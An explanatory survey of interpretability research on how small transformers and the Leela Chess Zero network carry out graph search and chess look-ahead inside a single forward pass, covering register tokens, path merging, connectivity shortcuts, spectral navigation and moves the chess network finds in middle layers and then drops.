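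The network gets further by running several climbs in parallel. Some token positions hold nothing it still needs, such as the commas, and also the parent tokens, since layer 1 has already copied their content to the child positions. The network uses positions like these as working memory, and Brinkmann and colleagues call them register tokens. In layer 1, a register token copies in a node from the edge list, which they call a subgoal, and the following layers climb from that node as they do from the goal.

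These register tokens come before the goal in the prompt, so the goal can't influence their choice of subgoal. Brinkmann and colleagues first describe the choice as random, but across 1,000 trees they found that a given position usually picks the same node label. Position 36, for instance, mostly picks node 6, except in trees where node 6 is a leaf, and so never appears as a parent, or where it appears only later in the list. The preference is visible in the weights, where the vector for a position matches the vector for one particular label. The labels are arranged differently in each tree, so the subgoal's location still varies.

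Suppose that on the ten-edge path, the register token at position 39 happened to start from 7 and the one at position 44 from 1. (The paper doesn't list the actual subgoals in words, so these are chosen for illustration.) By the end of layer 4, each chain has its starting node and three ancestors:

- The final position holds 15, 13, 4, 7.
- Position 39 holds 7, 11, 5, 1.
- Position 44 holds 1, 8, 0, 10.

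The first two chains share node 7 and the last two share node 1. If layer 5 copies the second chain into the final position and layer 6 copies the third, the combined chain reaches 10, a child of the root and the right answer. Less convenient starting points would add less. For example, a register token that started from 4 would hold 4, 7, 11 and 5, extending the first chain by only two nodes.

Brinkmann and colleagues inferred the expected segment from the attention patterns, which are close to all-or-nothing, and used it as the label for a linear probe. The probe recovered the segment from the register token's activations after layer 4 with an F1 score of 92.82 out of 100. This supports the idea that the segments are present, but the labels depend on the researchers' interpretation of the attention patterns, and the probe result doesn't show whether later layers use the segments.

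They also replaced the activations at the register tokens after layer 4 with those from another tree, testing only nodes where the network has to choose between children. The replacement had no effect for paths of up to four edges, very little at five, and a large effect beyond five. The effect appears just as paths become too long for the single chain to climb. This is strong evidence that the register tokens matter on long paths, although other things matter there too.

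### The fallback rule

Brinkmann and colleagues found that the last two layers also apply a rule that involves no search. At the final position, the heads in layers 5 and 6 attend to the child position of every edge except those leaving the current node. Each attended edge lowers its child's score and raises its parent's. The rule also lowers the score of every node already on the path.

On the first example tree, suppose the path has reached node 7, whose children are 6 and 5. The heads skip 7→6 and 7→5, so neither child loses score from those edges. Node 6 gains score because it is the parent in 6→13, but node 5 is a leaf and gains none. Elsewhere in the tree, a node with both a parent and a child gains roughly as much as it loses, while a leaf only loses. The rule therefore favours children of the current node that are not leaves. Probes for the current node's children and for whether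 those children are leaves fit the timing. Both probes scored 0 after layer 4, then about 48 and 50 respectively after layer 5, and about 98 and 96 after layer 6.

If the network has made no mistake so far, the goal is below the current node. If the goal is also at least two edges away and one child is a leaf, this rule always picks the right child, because the leaf can't be the goal and has nothing below it. The rule doesn't determine the next step only when both children have children of their own.

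On long paths that is rare, because the path uses up most of the nodes. A path of 14 edges leaves one node over, which must be a leaf, and a path of 15 edges leaves none, so there are no forks. With 13 edges, there is at most one fork on the path where the rule can't choose. The ten-edge tree above is harder, because its five spare nodes are all on the dead branch that starts at 14. Both of the root's children, 10 and 14, have children of their own, so the rule can't choose between them. Every later node on the path before the goal has only one child.

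If this account is right, medium-length paths should be the hardest, since they are too long for a simple climb and still leave room for undecided forks. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) retrained the model and found that after two passes through the training data, it got medium-length examples wrong most often. They suggest a similar reason, that trees with medium-length paths are more balanced and require more choices.

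Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the scrubbing test, but to allow for both mechanisms they did not scrub what the last two heads read from the register tokens and from the child positions of the edges. The model then kept most of its performance at all path lengths. This is weaker evidence than the original result on short paths, because the revised test does not check most of what those two heads do on long paths.

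### One network, several schedules

Taken together, these results give the network a schedule that depends on the distance from the current node to the goal:

| Distance to the goal | Layers 2 to 4 at the final position | Layers 5 and 6 at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 edges | climb to the current node | no climbing left to do |
| 4 or 5 edges | climb three edges | finish the climb |
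| 6 edges or more | climb three edges | merge segments and apply the fallback rule |

The layer that performs search step 5 therefore varies. On a five-edge path, it is layer 6. On a ten-edge path, a register token that started from the right node may have performed the step by layer 2, though the final position doesn't get the result until a merge. The ordering constraint from the first section allows this.

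The schedule also changes partway through an answer. On the ten-edge path, the first five tokens fall under the bottom row of the table. Once the path reaches node 5, the goal is five edges away, and the network could find the rest by climbing alone. The register tokens come before the goal in the prompt, so their segments are the same whether the goal is near or far, and on a short path those segments go unused.

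The scrubbing and patching results both show the change after five edges, although layer 6 could in principle have handled a sixth. When the goal is six edges away, the right child of the current node is five edges above the goal, and the schedule assigns that node to layer 6. The last two heads therefore seem to have learned to do something else at that distance.

Masking may be part of the reason the network doesn't double its distance at every layer, though six doublings would be more than enough for a path of 15 edges, as Maltoni and Ferrara point out. To double, the position that holds 15→9 would have to read the position that holds 1→15, which it can do only if 1→15 comes earlier in the list. When the list runs from the leaves up to the root, the edge above always comes later. The edge positions then can't build longer segments of the path, and a chain that reads them moves up one edge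 at a time. The register tokens in the published examples all sit at position 36 or later, where most of the list is visible.

### Repeats of the study and its limits

Maltoni and Ferrara started from the original code and data and changed three things. They measured accuracy on complete paths, as the original paper describes, because the code measured it per token. They replaced the separate parent and child tokens for each node, which Brinkmann and colleagues had listed as a limitation, with a single token. They also removed a bias in the trees. The program that generated them built the path to the goal first and then attached the remaining nodes in numerical order, so any child of a parent off the path had a higher number than its parent. An edge to a lower-numbered child therefore meant that the parent was on the path.

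The retrained model reached 99.9%, and Maltoni and Ferrara say that the bias doesn't invalidate the original findings, which their experiments confirmed. However, they only inspected the network and didn't replace any activations, so they didn't independently repeat the scrubbing and patching tests. They also say that nobody yet fully understands how the network merges segments. It is unclear how much the bias affected the model in the original analysis, because some of the trees printed in that paper don't follow the pattern. In the first example above, for instance, node 7 is off the path and has 6 as a child.

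Their other experiments show that the result depends heavily on the order in which the network writes the path. A two-layer model without MLPs reached only 54% when it wrote paths from root to goal. When it wrote the same paths from goal to root, it reached 99.7% after two passes through the data, because each written token completes one step of the climb. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* proves that one layer with two heads can produce the root-to-goal path if it first writes the path upward. One head finds the next node, and the other controls the switch from climbing to descending.

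Maltoni and Ferrara also cut one edge in each tree and trained the full model to output only whether the root still connects to the leaf. It scored 80 to 90% on the biased trees and about 50 to 60% on the corrected ones, where guessing gives 50%. The model had enough layers to climb the tree, but training on a single yes or no didn't teach it to. Maltoni and Ferrara think that writing the whole path helps because the last nodes are close to the goal, which makes them easy cases that the network learns first.

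*Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) reports that a transformer finding a path from 4 to 7 merges the edges 4→5 and 5→7 to choose 5. The paper offers little help in deciding between climbing from the goal and joining segments, because the two schedules are nearly the same on a path of two edges.

The detailed causal evidence therefore still comes from one model. Brinkmann and colleagues cite research in which small changes in the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms for the same task, and they leave open whether large language models use a similar mechanism. They say they analysed only prompts whose edges run from the leaves up to the root, though they trained on shuffled lists. Their preliminary observations suggest that other orders lead to similar mechanisms with different register tokens. The published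 version does show attention patterns for individual lists in mixed order, including the ten-edge example, but the scrubbing scores and patching results apply only to the leaf-to-root order.

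## Transformers that double their search distance at each layer

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* studies small transformers in which every token position can read every other, unlike in Brinkmann and colleagues' network. A search can therefore grow from all the nodes at once, and the distance it covers can double at each layer, as the proofs on depth show is possible. The trained networks do search this way, but they often join shorter segments than they could, and how far they can search depends heavily on the graphs they were trained on.

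### The task and the look-ahead

Each input lists the edges of a directed acyclic graph in random order, followed by a start node and a goal node with at least one path between them. The network outputs only the next node on such a path, so it has to do the whole search in one forward pass. In the paper's example, the edges are 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, the start is 8, the goal is 6, and the answer is 3.

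The researchers measure the difficulty of an input by its look-ahead,

L = min(|P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ|),

where P is the path from the start to the goal, the Sᵢ are the other paths that leave the start and share nothing else with P, and the bars count edges. The formula takes a minimum because a search can finish in two ways. It can find the goal, or it can run every other branch to its end and choose the remaining child by elimination. On the seven-node graph from the first section, the goal is four hops from S, but the branch through D ends after two, so the look-ahead is only 2.

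### Three kinds of training graph

The researchers trained six-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on 883 million examples each. The graphs had up to 41 nodes, and the researchers generated them in three ways:

- For naive graphs, they placed the nodes in a row, gave each one between one and four parents to its left, and picked the start and the goal at random. Most of these graphs have a look-ahead of 1 or 2, and look-aheads above 6 almost never occur.
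- For star graphs, they put the start at the centre, ran several chains of equal length outward from it, and put the goal at the end of one chain.
- For balanced graphs, they chose the look-ahead first, with every value equally likely. They then built a path of L edges to the goal and at least one other branch of L or L+1 edges.

A balanced graph also gets a chain leading into the start and some extra nodes with random parents and children. Without these, the start would be the only node with no incoming edge, and every other node would have exactly one. A network could learn to exploit these regularities instead of searching. The long side branches also help by removing the short dead ends that make elimination easy.

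The table gives the share of correct answers on new graphs:

| Training graphs | Naive | Star | Balanced, L=4 | L=5 | L=12 | L=14 | L=16 | L=20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99% | 81% | 93% | 26% | 40% | 51% | 50% | 49% |
| Star | 65% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Balanced, L up to 20 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Balanced, L up to 12 | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 67% | 49% |

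The network trained on naive graphs scored 99% on graphs of the same kind but failed almost completely once the look-ahead reached 5. Its accuracy rose to 50% at look-aheads of 14 or more, but that is about what guessing would give, because a 41-node graph has room for only two branches that long.

### Path merging, layer by layer

The researchers' hypothesis is path merging, in which each layer joins the sets of nodes stored at two tokens. To see which sets the networks joined, they analysed 100 graphs with a look-ahead of 9 and recorded, for nodes on the path to the goal, which node copied from which. Call the nodes on the path v₀ (the start) to v₉ (the goal). In the network trained on look-aheads up to 20, each node copied mostly from the node one step before it in layers 1 and 2, from the node two steps before it in layer 3, and from the node four steps before it in layer 4. If every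 copy carries the whole stored set, the goal's token fills up as follows:

| Layer | v₉ copies from | Set at v₉ afterwards | Hops covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v₈ | v₈, v₉ | 1 |
| 2 | v₈ | v₇ to v₉ | 2 |
| 3 | v₇ | v₅ to v₉ | 4 |
| 4 | v₅ | v₁ to v₉ | 8 |

After layer 4, the set contains v₁, the child of the start that is the right answer, but not the first node of the other branch. Two layers remain to move this result to the final position and output it.

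The search runs backward because each node collects its ancestors. Layer 4 covers the fifth to eighth steps of a backward breadth-first search. It can do this only because v₅ has collected its four nearest ancestors by the end of layer 3.

The network trained on look-aheads up to 12 has a less regular pattern. In layers 1 and 4, nodes copied mostly from earlier nodes on the path, while in layers 2 and 3 they copied mostly from later ones. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* suggests that the direction may depend on the initial random weights, though the two networks also had different training graphs. Either way, an alignment that is correct for one network may be wrong for another that solves the same task.

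### Rebuilding the computation for one input

The researchers didn't assume path merging and then look for it. They developed a method that reconstructs, for a single input, which attention operations produced the answer. An attention operation here means one token copying from one other token in one layer. The method has five steps:

1. Run the network normally and record its activations, attention weights and output scores.
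2. In the last layer, change each attention weight at the final position, first to zero and then to the largest weight in its row. If either change lowers the score of the network's answer by more than a threshold, mark the operation as important. The increase is necessary because at some layers a token attends strongly to every token except one, and the information comes from the exception.
3. Change the weights in all earlier layers in the same way. Mark an operation as important if it lowers the answer's score or substantially alters an important weight in the last layer.
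4. For each important operation, find out which parts of the input cause it. Replace one node's label with an unused label throughout the input, or erase one token's position, and check whether the match between the two tokens in the operation changes. Attention in the earlier layers stays frozen meanwhile, to isolate the effect on this layer.
5. Work forward from the first layer, where each token contains only its own label and position. Keep an operation if both of its tokens already contain the information it depends on, and then add that information to the receiving token. At the end, discard every operation that has no chain of kept operations leading to the output.

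For layer 4 in the example above, the method should find that v₉ copies from v₅ because both tokens contain the label v₅. Layer 3 brought that label to v₉, so the operation is explainable.

The researchers count an input as explained by path merging if, for every node on the path to the goal, an unbroken sequence of merges leads from that node's token in the first layer to the final token in the last. They tested 2,000 inputs, with 100 naive graphs and 100 inputs for each look-ahead from 1 to 19. In the network trained on the full balanced set, 92 to 99% of inputs met this criterion at every look-ahead. In an untrained network with random weights, 5% of the naive graphs and 5% of the inputs with a look-ahead of 1 met it, and none of the others did.

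The control shows that the method doesn't find path merging in arbitrary weights. It doesn't show that an explained input is one the network solved by path merging, and comparing the scores with the accuracies gives a reason for doubt:

| Training graphs | Look-ahead | Correct answers | Path merging found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, L up to 20 | 19 | 98% | 92% |
| Balanced, L up to 12 | 19 | 50% | 84% |
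| Naive | 5 | 26% | 88% |
| Naive | 19 | 52% | 67% |

At a look-ahead of 5, the network trained on naive graphs answered about three quarters of the inputs wrongly, yet the method found path merging in 88% of all inputs. The network must therefore have answered most of that 88% wrongly. One possible reason is that the criterion covers only the nodes on the correct path. If nodes from a wrong branch also reach the final token, the input still counts as explained, although the network has no way to tell the branches apart.

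The method also tests the sets only indirectly, through the attention weights. An interchange intervention would test them more directly. In the example, we could replace the vector at v₅ after layer 3 with one from a graph where v₅ descends from the other child of the start. If the goal's token gets its distant ancestors from v₅, the network should now choose that other child. Compute is another limitation, since the number of forward passes grows with the number of attention weights, and a six-layer network reading 128 tokens has 98,304 weights per input.

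### Why the distance doesn't double at every layer

The researchers call a merge maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer. Suppose node 1 holds {1, 2}, and layer 2 merges in node 2's set. The merge is maximal if it adds {2, 3}. If it adds only {2}, node 1's set does not grow. In the network trained on the full balanced set, 69 to 86% of merges were maximal, depending on the look-ahead. In the network trained on look-aheads up to 12, 65 to 80% were.

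The accuracy of the network trained on look-aheads up to 12 also suggests that its search distance does not double regularly at each layer. The network scored 99% at a look-ahead of 13, 96% at 14, 84% at 15, 67% at 16 and 53% at 17. With full doubling, the distance covered would go from 8 to 16 in a single layer, so a network that could handle 12 hops could also handle 16.

This happens because the training task doesn't reward doubling. If the covered distance is 1 after the first layer and doubles at each later layer, six layers could cover 32 hops. The longest look-ahead that fits in the input is 20, and this network was trained only on look-aheads up to 12. Suppose its layers instead covered 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 14 hops. Both schedules answer every training graph correctly, so training doesn't favor either one. The slower schedule fails only at look-aheads above 14, which never occurred in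 training.

Spare layers therefore make the search steps harder to locate. A network with exactly as many layers as doubling requires must make the largest possible merge at every layer to answer correctly at the longest distance. With spare layers, it can merge early, late or partially, and differently on each input, so we can at best say which layers usually perform a given search step.

### Larger graphs, larger networks and written steps

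The networks learn the task less reliably as the graphs grow. For each maximum graph size tested, up to about 50 nodes, the researchers trained 14 copies of an eight-layer network with different random starting weights. After 236 million examples, the share of copies that had reached 99.5% accuracy on the training graphs fell to nearly zero at the largest sizes. Too few layers can't be the reason, because eight layers of doubling would cover 128 hops. The remaining copies might still have learned the task with more training, since the successful 41-node networks above saw almost four times as many examples, in larger batches.

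Larger networks didn't help when the researchers compared sizes from 0.9 to 60.4 million parameters on graphs of up to 31 nodes. The larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but the number of examples needed to get past it showed no clear relation to size. The results were similar for networks that could read only earlier tokens and used a more modern method of encoding position, and when the researchers rewrote each edge as a sentence, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

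The researchers then allowed intermediate steps. In the depth-first version, the network receives the graph and the list of nodes visited so far, and predicts the next node to visit. In the example above, after visiting 8, 4 and 1, it should return to 8 and choose 3. Each forward pass now has to compute only one move of the search, and three layers were enough to learn the training task at every graph size tested, up to 47 nodes. Learning was still slower on larger graphs. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more total computation, because each example required more.

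In the same task, a seven-layer network trained in the ordinary way was perfect when it didn't have to backtrack, but only 15% accurate when it had to go back past 15 visited nodes. Inserting random blank tokens between the visited nodes during training raised that accuracy to 87%. The blank tokens helped with longer backtracking distances but not with larger graphs.

In the other version, called selection-inference, the network does each step in two parts. It selects a visited node that still has an unvisited child, then names that child. Four-layer networks also struggled here as the graphs grew, and again adding parameters didn't help. They were good at selecting the node but poor at naming its child on large graphs. Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer construction can choose an unvisited child of the current node, so the difficulty probably comes from training rather than from having too few layers.

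*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* concludes that standard training won't produce transformers that solve the search task robustly, though it allows that much larger models, a different training order or looped layers might help. The evidence for a ceiling is a trend among networks of at most about 60 million parameters, on graphs of at most about 50 nodes, so we can't tell from it where a large language model would fail. Language models learn from text, not from a balanced set of graphs, so they may never learn path merging, or they may use it only for the short distances common in their data. The results do show that gradient training can produce a search that covers much more than one hop per layer, so we can't assume that a language model with 80 layers is limited to 80 search steps in one pass.

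### Tripling the distance, and a shortcut that counts neighbours

The search distance can more than double at each layer. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can correctly decide which nodes are connected in every undirected graph whose diameter (the greatest distance between any two connected nodes) is at most 3ᴸ. Each token represents one node, and its vector initially lists that node and its neighbours.

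A row of ten nodes, numbered 0 to 9, shows where the factor of three comes from. Node 0 starts with the set {0, 1} and node 2 with {1, 2, 3}. Because these sets overlap, attention at node 0 in layer 1 selects node 2 and copies its set, which extends node 0's reach to node 3. After layer 1, node 0 holds 0 to 3 and node 6 holds 3 to 9. These sets overlap at 3, so layer 2 extends node 0's reach to node 9. In general, if every set extends m hops, the sets of two nodes 2m apart can overlap, and copying the farther node's set extends the reach to 3m hops. In the notation of Ye and colleagues, A is the matrix of edges, including a link from each node to itself, and a layer that receives Aᵐ can produce A²ᵐ·Aᵐ = A³ᵐ.

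This relies on the edges being undirected. In a directed graph, two nodes can both lead to a third even if neither can reach the other, so an overlap in the nodes they can reach doesn't prove that there is a path between them.

Ye and colleagues also prove a matching limit. For any choice of non-negative weights in their simplified design, the network fails on some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1, provided the graphs have enough nodes. The networks they trained had the same limit, although their weights could be negative. Two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate on pairs of nodes up to 9 hops apart, and three-layer networks on pairs up to 27 hops apart. Neither was reliable at longer distances. An ordinary two-layer transformer was also limited to 9 hops.

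Networks don't always find this algorithm. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs, and the networks answered almost perfectly on graphs of that kind. The researchers then tested them on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, or two separate groups of ten with every possible edge inside each group. The networks got almost none of these graphs entirely right, even though no path in them is longer than 9 hops.

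The researchers explain this by dividing the weights into two parts. One part combines the sets of nearby nodes, as in the example. The other is a shortcut that ignores the edges between particular nodes and adds up totals over the whole graph, which in effect predicts that two nodes are connected if both have many neighbours. This guess works well on dense random graphs but badly on graphs made of two separate groups. Training graphs that contain connected nodes more than 3ᴸ hops apart strengthen the shortcut, because only the shortcut can answer "connected" for those pairs. Disconnected graphs weaken it, because it wrongly predicts connections between their separate parts.

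When Ye and colleagues trained only on graphs of diameter 9 or less, the ordinary two-layer transformer generalised to the separate chains. A one-layer network, whose limit is 3, did best when trained on graphs of diameter up to 3. With a maximum of 2, it failed on longer chains, and with a maximum of 4, it struggled on short ones too.

The same consideration may explain why adding layers to the original networks didn't make them generalise. With three layers the limit is 27, and a 20-node graph has a diameter of at most 19, so the failure can't be due to paths that are too long. But no training graph reaches the limit, so the deeper network has spare layers, as did the six-layer network trained on look-aheads up to 12.

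A network that relies on the shortcut has no search steps to locate, even if it scores well on its training distribution. The evidence that Ye and colleagues' networks run the algorithm comes from the structure of the weights and the sharp cutoffs at 9 and 27 hops, not from swapping the stored sets.

### Shortest paths without search steps

A network can also find paths with a more geometric method. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers, in which each token can read only earlier tokens, to write out shortest paths in undirected graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. The two-layer models reached about 99.4% accuracy on unseen graphs, while one-layer models failed to learn the task.

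In the prompt, a marker token follows each edge. After layer 1, the vectors at these markers behave like coordinates, so edges that are close together in the graph have similar vectors. In layer 2, some attention heads attend to the edges touching the current node, and others to the edges touching the target. The researchers found no sign of a search that spreads outward hop by hop.

The coordinates resemble those from a standard method in spectral graph theory. The method starts with the line graph, which has one node for every edge of the original graph and links two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. It then uses the line graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) for each linked pair, where dᵢ is the number of links node i has. The eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues change slowly across the line graph, so their entries can serve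 as coordinates for the original graph's edges.

The graph from the first section, with its edges made two-way, is a single line, E–D–S–A–B–C–G. The first of these eigenvectors gives its six edges the following coordinates:

| Edge | E–D | D–S | S–A | A–B | B–C | C–G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.51 | −0.45 |

The procedure that Cohen and colleagues call Spectral Line Navigation finds a path from S to G by comparing the edges at S with the edge at G. S–A is closer to C–G (0.64) than D–S is (0.96), so the next node is A. Repeating this comparison at each new node gives B, C and G.

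The coordinates describe all the distances at once, and the network uses the same two layers to choose a node four hops from the goal as to choose one next to it. No layer holds the set of nodes within two hops of S, or any other state of a breadth-first search, so assigning hops to layers would be meaningless for this network. The written path still advances one node per token.

Several results support this account. In the four-head model, the distances between edge vectors correlated with the spectral distances at 0.92. During training, accuracy improved at the same time on all paths of three or more nodes, whereas we might expect a network learning to search hop by hop to master short paths first. Cohen and colleagues also predicted that the network would need vectors with more than 45 numbers, because a 10-node graph can have 45 edges. Networks with 64-number vectors learned the task,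 while those with 32-number vectors failed unless the graphs had 25 edges or fewer.

But none of this evidence comes from changing the edge vectors and observing the output. Edges that are few hops apart also tend to have similar spectral coordinates, so a network that stored ordinary distances might show a similar correlation. Many other methods that store something for every edge would need vectors of about the same size. Spectral Line Navigation itself solved 99.32% of the test problems, but Cohen and colleagues used more eigenvectors on graphs where one wasn't enough. This score therefore seems to depend on choosing the number of eigenvectors for each graph.

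The small number of layers doesn't settle whether these networks use a conventional search either. The greatest possible distance in a 10-node graph is 9 hops, which is exactly what two layers can cover by tripling the search distance at each layer. The tripling result applies to networks where every token can read every other, and it concerns whether two nodes are connected, not which path is shortest. Still, two layers could in principle hold more of a conventional search than their number suggests, and only an intervention on the edge vectors could show whether these networks use one.

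## A chess network that finds some winning moves in middle layers and then drops them

The networks in the last two sections received their whole graph as input. A chess network receives only the current position and has to compute any later positions it uses, which should limit it to a few lines of play. The best-studied example is Leela Chess Zero, an engine that pairs a neural network with an external search program. The program uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, exploring future positions one at a time and using the network to choose which moves to try. The network also plays well without the program, running once through its layers to give every legal move a probability. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network alone reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

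The network Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer with roughly 100 million parameters, 24 attention heads per layer and 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. Each of the 64 squares is one token, and each token can attend to every other. The output stage, or policy head, scores a move using only the last layer's output vectors for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers might likewise store future moves on the squares those moves involve.

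### How a later move affects the first one

Jenner and colleagues use "move" for one player's turn, so the third move is the first player's second turn. In their main example, White puts a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The knight move only works because of the rook move. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, information about h4 should influence its choice of g6.

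The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that have a single winning line and that Leela solves but a smaller, weaker version of it doesn't. For each puzzle, they searched for a small change to the board that alters Leela's answer but barely affects the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board, replaced its vector at one square in one layer with the vector from the changed board, and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell. The log odds of a move with probability p are ln(p/(1−p)).

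In early layers, the square where the two boards differ has the largest effect. In late layers, the landing square of the first move does. Both results are as expected, because the information enters at the first of these squares and the policy head reads it at the second. In middle layers, the landing square of the third move also has a large effect. Replacing its vector in layer 10 lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other 61 squares lowers them by only 0.55 on average.

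The information then has to get from h4 to g6. Much of it seems to go through attention head 12 in layer 12, which often copies information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. When Jenner and colleagues set only the attention weight connecting those two squares to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights all at once had a much smaller effect.

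Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads, spread across the layers, whose attention follows the legal moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. They stopped the heads for the third move's piece from reading the square it lands on, but still let them read the move itself. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, all with lines longer than three moves.

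Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move from the network's activations, given the landing square of the first. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights.

This is good causal evidence that a later move affects the choice of the first, at least in these puzzles. But the puzzles are unusual, because in 83% of them the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also tested only one line of play per position, so they claim look-ahead but leave open whether the network compares lines, which they would call search.

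### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. For most types of five-move puzzle, replacing the vector at the fifth move's landing square lowers the log odds of the correct first move. The seventh move is close to the limit, since a probe predicts its landing square with low accuracy, though still better than a probe on a random network.

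The moves of a line don't map onto successive layers in any simple way. Cruz found that head 12 in layer 12 appears to carry back information about both the third and the fifth moves, which we might expect to travel in different layers if the network handled one move per layer. The head responds when two successive moves land on one square and the next lands elsewhere, whether these are moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. Other heads in layers 12 and 13 seem to do similar work in other kinds of position.

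Cruz also tested whether the network weighs more than one line. He selected 609 three-move puzzles in which Leela gives each of two good first moves a probability of about one half, and in which the two lines use four different squares for the player's moves. Disturbing the third-move square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. We would expect this if the network evaluates both lines and compares them. Cruz cautions that he can't tell from his results whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

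### Reading a move out of every layer

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) asked which move the same network would choose if it stopped early. To take an intermediate readout after layer k, they set the output of every later attention and MLP block to zero and gave the resulting 64 vectors to the unchanged policy head. Leela rescales its vectors after every block. They kept this rescaling but removed its constant offsets, a choice that changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. The method has no trained parts, so it can't learn to imitate the final answer.

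They then had the readouts play each other, always choosing the most probable move, from 200 standard openings with both colours. Here are some of the resulting Elo ratings:

| Readout after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

Sandmann and colleagues divide the network's rise in playing strength into three phases. Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, by only 89 points over the next five layers, and then by 1,186 points between layer 10 and the output. The last layer adds 598 of those points.

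They also used Kendall's τ to compare each readout's ranking of the moves with the full network's. This statistic is the share of move pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order, so 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings. On 10,000 positions, τ was negative in early layers, stayed near zero through the middle layers and rose sharply only from about layer 12. Counting only moves that were among the top five at some layer made almost no difference, so the low values don't come from reordering moves that every layer ranks low. The spread of the probabilities also stayed about the same from layer to layer. The readouts therefore reorder the moves, mostly near the end, rather than gradually sharpening a vague version of the final answer.

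Two of their puzzles show this. In both, Black gives up a piece to force checkmate. The table shows the probability of selected moves at each readout:

| Layer | Puzzle 1: knight to g3 (correct) | Puzzle 1: queen to g1 | Puzzle 1: rook to h6 | Puzzle 2: queen takes f1 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 45.7% |
| 6 | 26.7% | 22.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 9 | 19.0% | 49.0% | 9.4% | 56.1% |
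| 11 | 39.1% | 22.4% | 28.3% | 60.3% |
| 12 | 28.0% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 88.3% |
| 13 | 49.2% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 30.6% |
| 14 | 87.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 5.8% |

In the first puzzle, the correct move becomes the network's top choice at layer 6, loses that place at layer 9, regains it at layer 11, loses it again at layer 12 and is the top choice in the final output. In the second, the correct move is the top choice from the start and its probability reaches 88% at layer 12, but the probability then falls to 6% and the network plays a different move.

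### Solutions found and then lost

Sandmann and colleagues call a position a forgotten puzzle if the correct move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not at the output. The full network solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. Their figures imply that about 450 of the roughly 1,140 puzzles it misses had been solved at an earlier layer.

For closer study, the researchers built a larger set. They used filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, and also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves under the same basic filters. Sacrifices appear in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and most of the correct moves are checks or captures. In 68% of cases, the network chooses a quiet move instead. Forgotten puzzles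 also occur in other Leela networks of different widths and depths.

In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move is still ranked first after the last layer's attention block, so only the final MLP could displace it.

The training objective doesn't explain why the network drops these moves. Leela's developers train the policy head to match the share of visits that the external search program gives each move. Sandmann and colleagues ran that program on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The readout after layer 13 is closer to this target than the final output is in 77.5% of cases.

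### What overrides what

According to Sandmann and colleagues, look-ahead finds the right move and a learned preference for safe play then overrides it. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on forgotten puzzles to check that look-ahead works there. The third move's landing square again had an outsized effect in the middle and late layers, which faded after layer 11. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In more than 10% of forgotten puzzles, removing the single attention weight in layer 12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5.

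These tests measure the effect on the final output, so they don't require intermediate readouts to be reliable. Information about the winning line reaches the output, where it raises the probability of a move that still loses.

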